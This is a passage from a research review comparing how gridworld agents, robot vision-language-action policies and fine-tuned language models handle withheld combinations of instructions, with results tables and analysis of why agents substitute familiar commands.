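|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal transformer | 0.0% (0.0) | 0.0% (0.0) | 22.2% (0.01) | None |
| Recursive decoding | 3.1% (0.9) | 0.0% (0.0) | 21.94% (0.15) | Updated scenes |
| Recursive decoding, random headings | 43.6% (6.1) | 0.0% (0.0) | 21.95% (0.03) | Updated scenes and varied starting headings |
| Minimal model | 2.2% (1.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 98.4% (1.1) | Feedback on the choice of object |
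| Modules and invented adverbs | 0.0% (0.0) | 80.0% (6.1), from five examples | 76.8% (26.9) | Hand-designed modules, labels for each, 150 extra adverbs |
| Generated demonstrations | 3% (2) | 0% (0) | 80% (5) | Demonstrations from other networks |

(Exact match, averaged over three to ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets. Split G uses one example of "cautiously" unless stated.)

The highest scores found for networks that learn to produce the actions are 43.6% on D, 80.0% on G with five examples, and 98.4% on H, each from a different method. The results with a single example of "cautiously" are unclear. Setzler and colleagues list 11.9% for Kuo and colleagues' parse-based networks, but Qiu and colleagues list 1.1%, probably because the two papers used different versions of the results.

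*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) reports 100% on all eight splits from A to H, but its system doesn't learn to act. A language model translates the command into logical facts, and a logic program works out the actions.

We found no newer scores on these three splits from 2025 or 2026. Some recent work on recombination uses only text. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), for example, tests models on SCAN and on three benchmarks that require turning sentences into logical forms or database queries.

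### Why a decoder repeats familiar sequences

A decoder gives each action a probability that depends on the actions before it:

$$p(a_1,\dots,a_T\mid c,s)=\prod_{j=1}^{T}p(a_j\mid a_1,\dots,a_{j-1},c,s)$$

Here $c$ is the command, $s$ is the starting scene and $a_j$ is the $j$-th action. Training raises the probability of the demonstrated action after every beginning of an action sequence that occurs in the demonstrations. It only indirectly affects what the network does after other beginnings.

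Suppose the agent must pull a red circle while spinning. It has reached the circle and has just turned left four times. In training, a pull never follows a spin, so the agent's next action depends on which familiar pattern influences the network more.

The fixed scene creates another difficulty, because the network has to track the agent's position itself. Setzler and colleagues examined the decoder's internal state on the split for long sequences, where training sequences have at most 15 actions. A small additional network, given only that state, predicted the number of actions the baseline had produced to within one in 99.5% of cases. After the fifteenth action, the states clustered in a small region, apart from most of the states for earlier actions. The decoder had apparently based its behaviour on the step number, which is a poor guide to the agent's position in a longer walk.

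### Updating the scene after each action

Recursive decoding keeps the baseline's architecture but updates the network's input after each predicted action. A program carries out the action on the grid, and the network encodes the resulting scene before it predicts the next action. During training, the program carries out the demonstrated actions instead of the network's predictions.

On the original data, the method scores only 3.1%, although it should help with south-western targets. Once the agent has walked west into the target's column, the target is due south, and the agent has walked to many targets due south. The score is probably low because every gSCAN agent starts facing east. In an ordinary walk, an agent faces west with its target due south only if the target was originally to the south-west, so this intermediate situation is also missing from training.

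When Setzler and colleagues gave the agents random starting headings, the score rose to 43.6%. Random headings alone had barely helped the baseline, which scored only 0.29% even when the researchers also trained it on all the intermediate scenes as separate examples. The gain therefore seems to depend on both varied headings and a fresh scene before each action.

Exact match understates this success because it counts only the demonstrated route as correct. On plain walking commands, the agent ended at the target in 86.3% of the tests, and in over a third of these cases it took a different route. Sometimes it started in the wrong direction and then corrected itself. These alternative routes were within about five actions of the demonstrated length on average, whereas a random walk that stopped at the target needed about 250 extra actions.

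Recursive decoding also raises the score on long sequences from 2.1% to 84.4%, but it doesn't improve the score on "pull while spinning". The updated scene may not help much there because it is the same before and after a complete spin, so the network still has to use its record of past actions to determine whether the agent should pull or start spinning.

The method needs no extra labels, but it needs a simulator that shows the effect of each action. It is also slower because the network must process a scene for every action. Training took up to 72 hours on one GPU, compared with 24 for the baseline. A BabyAI agent gets an updated view from its environment anyway, so this drawback comes mostly from gSCAN's format.

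### A small network that keeps track of recent actions

Hein and Diepold's model has just under 50,000 trainable parameters, about a sixtieth of the transformer's 3 million. It also predicts one action at a time from the agent's current position, in four steps:

1. A recurrent network with fixed random weights turns the command into 64 numbers.
2. An attention step uses these numbers to pick a single cell, and passes on only that cell's position and contents.
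3. Another attention step uses the command to decide how much weight to give each of the last 20 actions and headings.
4. A small controller combines these results with the agent's position and heading, and chooses the next action.

The choice of a cell is

$$g^*=\arg\max_k\;(xW)\cdot g_k$$

where $x$ is the code for the command, $g_k$ lists the 16 features of cell $k$, and $W$ is a table of weights. A small change in $W$ usually leaves the chosen cell the same, which gives ordinary gradient training nothing to follow. Hein and Diepold therefore set these weights with an evolutionary strategy. In each round, the program tries eight random versions of $W$, scores them, and moves the next round's versions towards the more successful ones. Gradient training sets the other trainable weights.

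The model that scored 98.4% on H can also recombine actions other than spinning and pulling. When Hein and Diepold withheld "push while zigzagging" and "walk hesitantly" from training along with "pull while spinning", it scored 98.9% on the withheld pairs. With a tenth of the training data, it still scored 94.2% on H.

They then removed or changed parts of the model:

| Version | Random split | H |
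|---|---|---|
| Full model | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| No weight decay | 92.5% | 39.5% |
| No command-dependent weighting of past actions | 92.2% | 23.8% |
| A blend of all cells instead of a single cell | 89.6% | 65.5% |
| No feedback on the choice of object | 59.3% | 37.5% |
| No such feedback, but distances to the object instead of positions | 83.0% | 56.4% |

Weight decay is a training penalty that pushes weights towards zero. With both this penalty and the weighting of past actions, the controller relied mainly on recent steps. This probably explains much of the success on H. If the decision after a spin depends on the last few turns and the current command, it matters less that earlier spins led to pushes. Without the weighting of past actions, the score falls to 23.8%, close to the 22% that many other networks scored.

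The main extra requirement of the model is supervision that the standard gSCAN task doesn't provide: during training, the evolutionary strategy receives feedback on whether the model picked the correct object. Without this feedback, the score on H falls to 37.5%, but the score on the random split also falls, to 59.3%. The version without feedback picked the right cell in only 74% of the H tests, so much of the drop comes from choosing the wrong object rather than from failing to combine the actions.

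Even with the feedback, the model scores 2.2% on D. It picks the right object every time. It ends in the right row in 44% of cases and the right column in 23%, but never both. Like recursive decoding on the original data, it has current positions but no variety in starting headings. Random headings might help too, although Hein and Diepold didn't test them.

Their error analysis nearly provides the missing count of wrong objects on the yellow-square split. Across ten runs, the model picked a square in 97% of cases but a yellow object in only about 75%. Almost nine in ten of its wrong choices were therefore squares of another colour, compared with 27% if it had chosen at random among the eleven other pairings of colour and shape. This is strong evidence against uniform guessing among the wrong objects.

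These results are weaker evidence that agents substitute familiar commands. The figures don't separate blue and green squares, which are familiar targets, from red ones, which aren't. About half of the runs scored 90% to 99%, and the others 35% to 55%. An agent that ignored "yellow" and chose among the squares at random would score about 48%, so the agents in the lower-scoring runs could have been doing that.

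Hein and Diepold also found that the score on H can jump after one training update and fall after another, especially in versions without weight decay or the weighting of past actions. These changes don't show up in the score on familiar commands. A single trained network can therefore look good or bad depending on when training stops, which is a reason for caution about methods whose results differ widely between runs. Spilsbury and colleagues said they couldn't compare the minimal model with their own in detail because its code was unavailable. Hein and Diepold's paper now gives a public address for the code, but no independent replication has been found.

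### A separate module for manner

Ruis and Lake divide the work among four networks, for perception, navigation, interaction and manner (their "transformation module"). They train each network separately on correct inputs and outputs, and at test time each passes its results to the next.

Take the earlier example in which the agent stands against the western wall, facing east, and must pull a light red circle from two cells away while spinning:

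| Module | What it receives | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The command and the scene | The agent's cell and heading, and the circle's cell |
| Navigation | The command and these positions | East, East |
| Interaction | The command, the scene and the circle's cell | pull, pull |
| Manner | The command and "East, East, pull, pull" | turn left ×4, walk; turn left ×4, walk; turn left ×4, pull; turn left ×4, pull |

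The manner module receives a complete plan without any spinning. If $L$ is a left turn and $m_1,\dots,m_n$ are the moves in the plan, the rule for "while spinning" is

$$f(m_1,\dots,m_n)=L^4m_1\;L^4m_2\;\cdots\;L^4m_n$$

The final sequence has the correct length of 20 symbols. The rule treats a pull like any other move, so a program that applied the rule would not need an example of pulling while spinning.

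But the module is a neural network that has to learn this rule from examples, and the original examples show spinning only with walks and pushes. Dividing the task means the agent no longer has to find the circle and plan the route at the same time, but the withheld step remains. The modules alone averaged 25.9% on H, with a standard deviation of 32.1 points, against 19.0% for the baseline in the same experiments.

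The large improvement came when Ruis and Lake also trained the manner module on 150 invented adverbs. They wrote a small language of rewriting rules and sampled new manners from it, such as one that makes the agent take a detour before each step east. The modular system then reached 76.8% on H, while the single baseline network had reached only about 25% with the same adverbs, so the modules and the extra adverbs both mattered on this split.

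With five examples of "cautiously", the extra adverbs accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The baseline reached 76.3% with them, compared with 80.0% for the modular system. One invented adverb accounted for almost all of the gain by itself. It makes the agent turn right, left, left and right before moving, so the network had in effect been trained on a mirror image of "cautiously".

This makes the augmentation hard to judge. Ruis and Lake rejected any invented adverb with exactly the same rules as an original one, so "while spinning" couldn't return under another name. But the system could still learn from similar adverbs. For instance, an adverb that put four right turns before each move would make "pull while spinning" much less novel if the training data combined it with "pull". The more the invented adverbs resemble "while spinning", the weaker the score is as evidence of recombination.

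Researchers also had to choose the modules, write the rules and provide correct intermediate answers for each module. The design doesn't help on split D, where the score remains zero. But errors would be easy to locate. For example, if the manner module returned "walk, walk, pull, pull", the agent would have substituted the command without its adverb. Ruis and Lake don't report how often this happened.

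### Demonstrations made for the current scene

A pretrained language model can often solve a new problem after reading a few worked examples. Spilsbury and colleagues use this approach with networks trained only on gSCAN. Suitable examples are hard to find in the training data, because the correct actions depend on the scene and even the most similar training scene typically differs in about 10 of its 36 cells. Their method, DemoGen, makes new examples instead:

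1. One network hides about a fifth of the words in the command and fills the gaps, which produces related commands. For "pull the red circle while spinning", these might include "push the red circle while spinning" and "pull the red circle hesitantly".
2. The program removes duplicates and the original command, then keeps the 16 commands that seem most typical of the training data.
3. A transformer trained in the usual way carries out these commands in the current scene.
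4. Another transformer receives all 16 demonstrations with the original command and produces the answer.

During training, the program also randomly swaps the codes for the actions. The code that usually stands for "push" might stand for "pull" in one example and "walk" in the next. The final transformer therefore can't rely on memorized sequences and has to infer each code's meaning from the demonstrations.

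DemoGen scored 80% on split H, and 59% when a language model had paraphrased the commands into more natural English. Without the random codes, the score was 18%. Training an ordinary transformer on the generated demonstrations left its score at 22%, so the benefit came from having the demonstrations available while answering, not from more training data.

The choice of demonstrations also matters. Removing those with the target adverb lowered the score to 30%, and removing those with the target verb lowered it to 21%. The final transformer evidently uses information about both pulling and spinning. If it substituted the nearest familiar command, it would need only a demonstration of that command to copy, and it would fail.

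Spilsbury and colleagues checked whether the method puts the withheld pair back into training. About 3% of the generated commands contained both "pull" and "while spinning", and 0.3% of the recoded answers contained the withheld action pattern. The two coincided in 0.001% of the generated demonstrations. Direct leakage therefore looks negligible, but the random codes do give the network practice with four identical actions followed by a different one, so this general pattern is familiar on split H even though the actual pairing is new.

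They use the same point to explain the failures on D and G. Only 6% of the training data match the pattern for a south-western walk under any assignment of codes, and almost none match the pattern for "cautiously". But 6% is about 22,000 examples, so rarity seems an incomplete explanation for the 3% score on D. The demonstrations are also poor. Only 24% are both valid and correct on D, compared with 56% on H, presumably because the transformer that produces them can't walk south-west either. The score on D rises to 50% with ideal demonstrations written by a program.

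DemoGen has 88 million parameters and takes about three days to train on a GPU. It also has to generate demonstrations for every new scene, but it doesn't need labels for the target or hand-written rules for spinning.

DemoGen scores 66% on ReaSCAN's nested-clause test (C2), where earlier networks misread the command, and 28% on commands with a third condition (C1). The ordinary transformer in the same comparison scores 19% on C2 and 67% on C1. The scores are nearly reversed, which could mean that someone swapped the two labels in part of the table, so the 66% needs checking before it is treated as a solution to nested clauses.

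### Learning the rule or receiving it

There is a good case that these results show only that designers can supply the missing rule, not that agents can learn to follow new combinations of commands. The logic-programming system needs no experience of "cautiously" or south-western walks because its program already contains the rules. Ruis and Lake's modules separate the manner from the plan before training begins, a separation that gSCAN's grammar also makes. The researchers also knew which tests the networks had failed. It is therefore unsurprising that a method designed around spinning does little for south-western targets.

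A parallel result on SCAN shows how much a supplied rule can help. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) trains a model, MIRAGE, on randomly generated grammars and then gives it a specification of SCAN's grammar. MIRAGE scores 99.6% on SCAN without training on SCAN examples. But someone has to provide the specification, which contains much of what earlier networks were supposed to infer.

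Learning matters because supplying the structure often isn't enough. Ruis and Lake's modules divided the task in nearly the right way but still averaged only 25.9% on H without more varied adverbs. In the SCAN experiments, giving ordinary transformers the grammar information lowered their scores on some splits, apparently because training had not taught them to use it. The minimal model and DemoGen had no hand-written rule for spinning, so both had to learn how to use the information that their design made available.

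The minimal model's extra test is especially useful here because the same design handled three withheld verb-adverb pairs. Its internal structure gives some further support, since Hein and Diepold could switch off all but 13 of the controller's 100 hidden units without lowering its scores. They interpret this as evidence of simple, reusable parts. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) treats systematic behaviour and systematic internal representations as separate questions. The number of hidden units needed is only partial evidence about representations, because it doesn't establish that any of the 13 represents spinning independently of the verb.

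The results on H suggest that a network can learn to combine a familiar verb with a familiar manner if its inputs or training help it keep the two apart. They don't show that a network will discover this separation from ordinary demonstrations. A better test would fix the design first and then let other researchers choose the withheld combinations, including new routes as well as new pairs of verbs and adverbs. The minimal model would probably pass the part of that test that resembles H, but its 2.2% on D suggests that it would fail much of the rest.

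## Pretrained language models and robot policies on withheld combinations

Most gridworld agents start with no knowledge of language, so removing "yellow square" from the training set ensures that they have never seen the phrase before the test. A pretrained model has already learned from vast amounts of text, and often images, that surely include yellow squares. If researchers withhold the phrase only from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts the model to a task, they test whether the model can apply its earlier learning to that task. If it still fails, unfamiliarity with the words is an unlikely explanation.

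Sikarwar and colleagues tested GPT-3 and Codex in 2022, but both models are long out of date. Robot experiments from 2026 are more informative about current systems. Many of them test vision-language-action policies. These policies start from a model pretrained on images and text, then learn from recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Like the gridworld agent that walks to the blue square, a robot can successfully pick up the wrong object.

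### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, withheld pairings of an object and a place from training. A simulated robot arm faced an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker, and received an instruction such as "grasp the apple". The objects stood in five regions of the table, each 4 by 6 cm. Each object appeared in three of the regions during training and in the other two during the test. The policy therefore saw every object, region and test instruction in training.

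The policy was SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters.

| Pairings of object and region | Grasped the instructed object | Grasped any object | Ended near the instructed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Withheld | 0% | 31% | 2% |

(Shares of 100 simulated episodes.)

"Near" means within 5 cm. The corners of a region are 3.6 cm from its centre, so an arm that goes to the middle of the right region passes this test without locating the object precisely. The arm always found the right region on familiar pairings but almost never on withheld ones.

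The robot still grasped something in 31% of the withheld episodes. Nearly all of these grasps must have been of the wrong object, because the arm so rarely ended near the right one. Each could be a familiar-command substitution, such as carrying out "grasp the mug" when told to grasp the apple. But all four wrong objects are targets of familiar commands, so grasping one of them at random would produce the same record, and the substitution rate can't be used to distinguish the two explanations here.

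A learned habit of going to certain places seems a better explanation than a misread word. If the apple stood in only three regions during training, the policy may have learned to go to those regions when told to grasp it. Another object would be there during testing, and the arm might pick it up. Emukpere and colleagues don't record which object the arm grasped or which region it went to. Even that record would leave some doubt, because the instructed object stood in three of the four wrong regions during training, so an arm that chose a wrong region at random would go to one of those three 75% of the time.

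In the other 69% of the withheld episodes, the arm grasped nothing. These episodes count as breakdowns under the strict definition, although the movements may have looked purposeful. Emukpere and colleagues watched failures in a related series of tests and mostly saw smooth, confident grasping motions towards seemingly arbitrary places. The arm occasionally picked up an object by chance.

That observation comes from tests in which they scattered the objects more and more widely, so it may not describe the withheld pairings. When objects could stand anywhere on the table, SmolVLA grasped the instructed one in 2% of episodes and any object in 12%. With two objects on the table instead of five, it grasped something in only 4%, as expected if most of the grasps were accidents. The 31% for withheld pairings is much higher, which suggests that the arm was still going to places where objects usually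 stood.

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policy keeps much of its ability to grasp but loses the link between the instruction and the object. Their results support the loss of that link more strongly than the retained ability to grasp. The share of episodes with any grasp fell by nearly half on withheld pairings. Even when there was only one object somewhere on the table, SmolVLA picked it up just 15% of the time. They did not run the withheld pairings on π0.5, the larger policy in their study.

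### Robots that carry out the usual task

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for robots. A variant, LIBERO-CF, gives the robot a different but feasible goal in a LIBERO scene. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a robot completes the new goal and how often it instead completes the task it learned for that scene. The second figure is close to a direct count of how often the robot substitutes a familiar command for the one it was given.

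They compare vision-language-action policies with world action models, which predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do, and are often built on a model pretrained to generate video. The table's last column is calculated from the two scores, assuming that no episode counts as a success for both tasks.

| Policy | Completed the new goal | Completed the usual task | Usual task as a share of failures |
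|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 79% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 50% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 70% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% | 48.1% | 55% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% | 60.5% | 79% |
| OpenWAM | 5.1% | 80.9% | 85% |

(The first three are vision-language-action policies and the rest are world action models. Scores are averages over the four parts of LIBERO-CF, which has 50 tasks with 50 starting positions each.)

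For every policy, about half or more of the failures were competent executions of a familiar task. Guessing probably doesn't explain this, because OpenWAM completed the usual task 16 times as often as the new one. If it had chosen each goal equally often, it would have completed them at about the same rate, assuming they were equally difficult.

It is less clear that these policies misinterpreted the new instruction, because a policy that ignored its instructions and did whatever usually came next in each scene would score about the same. Giving the robot a blank or meaningless instruction in the same scenes would help tell these explanations apart. If it still did the usual task about as often, the scene would be the likely cause, whereas a lower rate would suggest that something in the new instruction had triggered the old task.

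Unlike the "yellow square" test, LIBERO-CF withholds pairings of a scene with a goal, much as Emukpere and colleagues withheld pairings of objects and regions. Its scores therefore show that a familiar scene can override an instruction, but they don't show whether these policies can combine two words that never appeared together in training.

### Why an instruction can have so little influence

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, give a simple argument for why imitation can teach a robot to ignore language. Let $a$ be the robot's action, $v$ the camera image and $\ell$ the instruction. Then

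$$I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The term on the left measures how much the instruction helps predict the action once the image is known. The term on the right is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, that uncertainty is zero and the instruction adds nothing, so a policy that ignores the instruction can imitate the demonstrations as well as one that follows it.

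The nested clauses in ReaSCAN had a similar problem, because the training data didn't determine what "that is" meant. Such ambiguity is a weaker explanation for a pretrained policy's failures, since the policy starts from a model that has already learned what the words mean. It is unclear whether that knowledge survives the robot training and, if it does, why it doesn't determine the robot's actions.

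Ji and colleagues find that some of it does survive in world action models. Their explanation is that two signals compete inside the network. Suppose the usual task in a scene involves object B, and the robot receives an instruction about object A. They assume that the network's representation of each object is a sum of a visual part $v$, a signal $P$ on the object that habit favours, and a signal $I$ on the object that the instruction names:

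| Instruction | Representation of A | Representation of B |
|---|---|---|
| About A | $v_A+I$ | $v_B+P$ |
| About B | $v_A$ | $v_B+P+I$ |

Subtracting B's representation from A's under each instruction gives

$$\Delta_A=v_A-v_B-P+I,\qquad \Delta_B=v_A-v_B-P-I$$

so that

$$I=\frac{\Delta_A-\Delta_B}{2}$$

This lets the researchers extract the instruction signal by showing the network the same image with two different instructions. They added 32 times this signal to the representation of the instructed object, without retraining the network. On the tasks that involve picking an object, OpenWAM's success rate rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, and the share of episodes in which it reached the right object rose from 7% to 80%. Shifting the signal associated with habit from the usual object to the instructed one worked about as well, raising success to 50.8%.

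These experiments are good evidence that both signals influence what the robot does. They are weaker evidence that the network encodes where to go without this intervention, because the researchers chose where to strengthen the signal and made it many times larger. Still, the result resembles the one in *Think before you act*, where one part of a gridworld network often located the red square while the part that chose actions did something else.

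Ji and colleagues also developed a training method based on this idea. During fine-tuning, they add small layers that predict which parts of the image contain the instructed object, and they remove these layers before the test. The method needs no new demonstrations, only the old images with alternative instructions and the correct object marked in each.

| Model | New goal, before | New goal, after | Usual task, before | Usual task, after |
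|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% | 74.6% | 60.5% | 12.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% | 29.8% | 48.1% | 28.9% |
| OpenWAM | 5.1% | 65.1% | 80.9% | 11.4% |

Some of this improvement comes from showing the networks the correct target for the kind of instruction they will face in the test. The researchers therefore trained another set of models without target labels from some of the scenes. In those scenes, OpenWAM completed the new goal 49.6% of the time and the usual task 32.0% of the time. This is far better than before the extra training, but on the same assumption, it still carried out the usual task in nearly two thirds of the remaining failures.

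Results were similar on LangGap, which has 59 tasks that change the object, destination, spatial description or action while keeping the layout of the scene. The method raised OpenWAM's success rate from 19.9% to 60.7% and InternW0-Δ's from 37.5% to 71.4%, but LingBot-VA's only from 16.3% to 21.5%. These rates cover only the new tasks, so they can't show whether robots that failed did the old tasks instead.

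A small test with a real robot most closely resembles the colour examples in gridworlds. The demonstrations showed the robot pressing a red button on a table that also held a green and a blue button. When told to press the green or the blue one, OpenWAM and LingBot-VA each failed in all ten trials, while InternW0-Δ succeeded in four. After training with marked targets, all three models succeeded every time. Ji and colleagues report only the success rates, not how often each model pressed the red button, which would have been easy to record.

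### Single instructions and chained ones

Some robot policies do handle new combinations well. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 and their own policy, APT, on 30 demonstrations of each of two real-world tasks. In one, the robot put listed items into a storage box and closed it, and in the other, it picked up an object and placed it on a plate. They then changed the instructions by using a different verb, replacing a noun with a synonym or swapping objects between the tasks. After a swap, for example, the robot had to put the pepper in the box and the red tea bag on the plate.

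Both policies kept nearly all of their performance. The swaps are withheld combinations in the usual sense, because the robots had practised handling the pepper and putting things in the box, but had never put the pepper in the box. Xu and colleagues report only the combined effect of all three changes, so the swaps may have been somewhat harder than the synonyms. But the combined loss was close to zero, so a large drop on the swaps is unlikely.

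Yet the same kind of policy fails a similar test in simulation. LIBERO-PRO, another variant of LIBERO, includes tests that replace the object named in the instruction with a different one in the same scene. On these tests, π0.5 scored 1% in three of the four groups of tasks and 0% in the other. It had presumably retained as much knowledge of language as the policy on the real robot, so the training data probably explain much of the difference. The demonstrations on the real robot covered a variety of instructions and object layouts, so the policy often couldn't infer the task from the scene alone, as it could in many LIBERO scenes.

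π0.5 failed on chained instructions on the real robot too. Xu and colleagues combined the two tasks in a single prompt, for example asking the robot to put the tea bag in the box, close it, and then place the pepper on the blue plate. In 20 trials, π0.5 never completed both tasks, although it could do each one when instructed separately. APT completed both in 13 trials.

| Outcome of the 20 chained trials | π0.5 | APT |
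|---|---|---|
| Completed both tasks | 0 | 13 |
| Did the wrong task, or switched at the wrong time | 12 | 2 |
| Chose the wrong object or place within a task | 8 | 4 |
| Failed physically | 0 | 1 |

π0.5 typically failed by trying to put every object in the box and never starting the second task. In training, the instruction for the storage task could list several items, so a robot that puts both the tea bag and the pepper in the box is acting as if it had been given that familiar instruction with both items listed. This looks like substituting a familiar command for the new one, but Xu and colleagues don't count this failure separately, and the 12 errors involving the wrong task or a badly timed switch may include other behaviour. In one pictured case, π0.5 finished the storage task correctly and then put the wrong object on the plate.

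APT (action expert pretraining) first trains the action expert, the part of the policy that generates movements, on images and actions without instructions, and then adds language. According to Xu and colleagues, the network can then improve its predictions mainly by using the instruction, since it has already learned what it can predict from the image alone. On LIBERO-PRO's object changes, the best version scored between 12% and 62%. It clearly relies more on the instruction than π0.5 does, but it still fails most of these tests in three of the four groups.

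Their paper also measures what a robot does when the instruction leaves the choice open. Told to "Move any can to the bowl" in a scene with four cans, a policy trained in the usual single stage chose the red can 61% of the time, the black one 36%, and the other two about 3% combined. When the instruction named a can, the policy chose that can more often.

When a policy has such strong preferences, uniform choice is a poor baseline for measuring substitution. Suppose this policy often took the red can after an unfamiliar instruction. Compared with a uniform choice among the cans, that would look like evidence of following a familiar command, but the policy might favor the red can whenever an instruction doesn't determine its choice. Its choices under an open instruction in the same scene give a better estimate of that tendency.

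### A frontier agent and a new two-step task

A general-purpose AI model can also control a robot directly. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra receives camera images and the positions of a simulated robot's arms, then outputs where the grippers should move next. It was not trained on the robot's demonstrations, while the comparison policies learned from 6,600 demonstrations of the 26 tasks in EBench, a benchmark of household, shop and factory work.

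In a small pilot, the instruction was to place a bookmark and then a pen on the same open book. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts without seeing a demonstration. The vision-language-action policy π0.5 and the world action model OpenWAM-α each failed in all ten.

The trained policies made two kinds of error, either stopping after they placed the bookmark on the book or moving the pen out of order. An attempt scored 0.5 if the robot placed the bookmark first but did nothing else correctly. If no other partial scores were possible, π0.5's average of 0.40 implies that it placed the bookmark and stopped in eight attempts, and OpenWAM-α's average of 0.35 implies that it did so in seven.

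Placing the bookmark and stopping correctly carries out an instruction that both policies were trained on. If these counts are right, most failures were substitutions in which the robot completed the familiar half of a new command. Similarly, π0.5 failed to move on to the second task on the chained prompts.

The pilot tests a sequence of placements and a new combination at the same time, though. The training demonstrations include placing a bookmark on a book and placing a pen in a holder or on a ruler, but never placing a pen on a book. A policy that stopped after placing the bookmark may not have processed the second half of the instruction, or may have been unable to carry it out. Testing a sequence of two familiar placements would distinguish these explanations, as would an instruction to place only the pen on the book.

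The agent's perfect score is also hard to compare with results on a compositional split, because nobody withheld any combinations from GPT-6 Astra's training data. That data presumably included many descriptions of objects lying on books. The result shows that the model could follow this instruction, but not how it would handle a combination absent from its training.

The agent follows instructions well, but across all of EBench it succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 55.3% for OpenWAM-α. On tasks that need high precision, it succeeded only 11.3% of the time. Its failures tend to come from the physical work, such as inserting a peg or coordinating two arms.

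One task shows a different drawback of relying on the instruction's wording. The instruction was to put every bowl into the dishwasher, but the demonstration also showed the door closed at the end. The agent succeeded in 5% of episodes, against 65% for π0.5. In seven of its failures, it loaded the bowls and declared the task complete with the door still open. Yao and colleagues treat this as a misjudgment of whether the task was finished, which is fair given the demonstration, but the agent had followed the instruction as written. Habits learned from demonstrations can help trained policies complete steps that the instruction omits, though the same habits interfere when the instruction changes.

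### Learning from examples and learning from results

All the trained robot policies in these comparisons learned mainly by imitating demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* tests whether two pretrained language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, recombine familiar parts better when training rewards the finished answer instead.

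Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each symbol in the correct answer, given the correct symbols before it. In the alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes eight complete answers to the same question. In the simplest version, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it is entirely correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to

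$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, no answer is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from their rewards. This helps to explain why the models first needed a period of supervised fine-tuning.

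| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, GRPO | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

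(Exact match, averaged over three runs, with the simple right-or-wrong reward. COGS asks for logical forms, and GeoQuery and CFQ for database queries.)

GRPO scored higher on every test, but the gains are modest, mostly between one and four points. They are largest on the SCAN test with longer outputs, where a more detailed reward raised Llama's score further, to 23.4%. Pretraining hasn't made these tests easy. On "turn left", both models score below the 90.3% that Lake and Baroni reported for a small network trained from scratch in 2017.

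The paper also examines the models' wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery. It takes three-symbol sequences from these answers, leaves out any that also occur in the correct answer, and checks how common the rest were in the training answers. Wrong answers from the supervised models contain more of the common sequences than those from the GRPO models. The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning encourages models to copy frequent patterns and that GRPO reduces this tendency.

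This is some of the most direct evidence that frequency in training matters, which the gridworld benchmarks could barely test. But a query made of common fragments needn't be the correct answer to any familiar question, so the measure doesn't show substitution in the strict sense. The comparison also uses each model's own errors. The GRPO models answer more questions correctly, and the questions they still get wrong may be ones where models are less likely to use common fragments. Comparing the two kinds of model on questions that both got wrong would address this.

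Another analysis compares the models' single answers with the best of ten. On longer SCAN outputs, Llama's accuracy was:

| Training | One answer | Best of ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 11.0% | 23.8% |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 18.6% | 23.8% |
| GRPO, detailed reward | 23.9% | 24.4% |

With ten attempts, the supervised model produces the right answer almost as often as the others. Reward training mostly made the right answer more likely on the first attempt, and added few correct answers that the supervised model couldn't already produce. The competing signals in the world action models suggest that they too can produce the right response but usually give a more practised one.

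These four text benchmarks, including SCAN, have no scene, so the results can't show whether GRPO would stop a robot from carrying out the usual task. A reward for the right outcome would at least penalise the robot for doing so.

Rewards alone weren't enough in Hill and colleagues' experiments with "not"; the agents also needed practice with many nouns. A robot trained with rewards would probably also need to see the same scene under different instructions, because otherwise it could earn the reward every time by doing the usual task.
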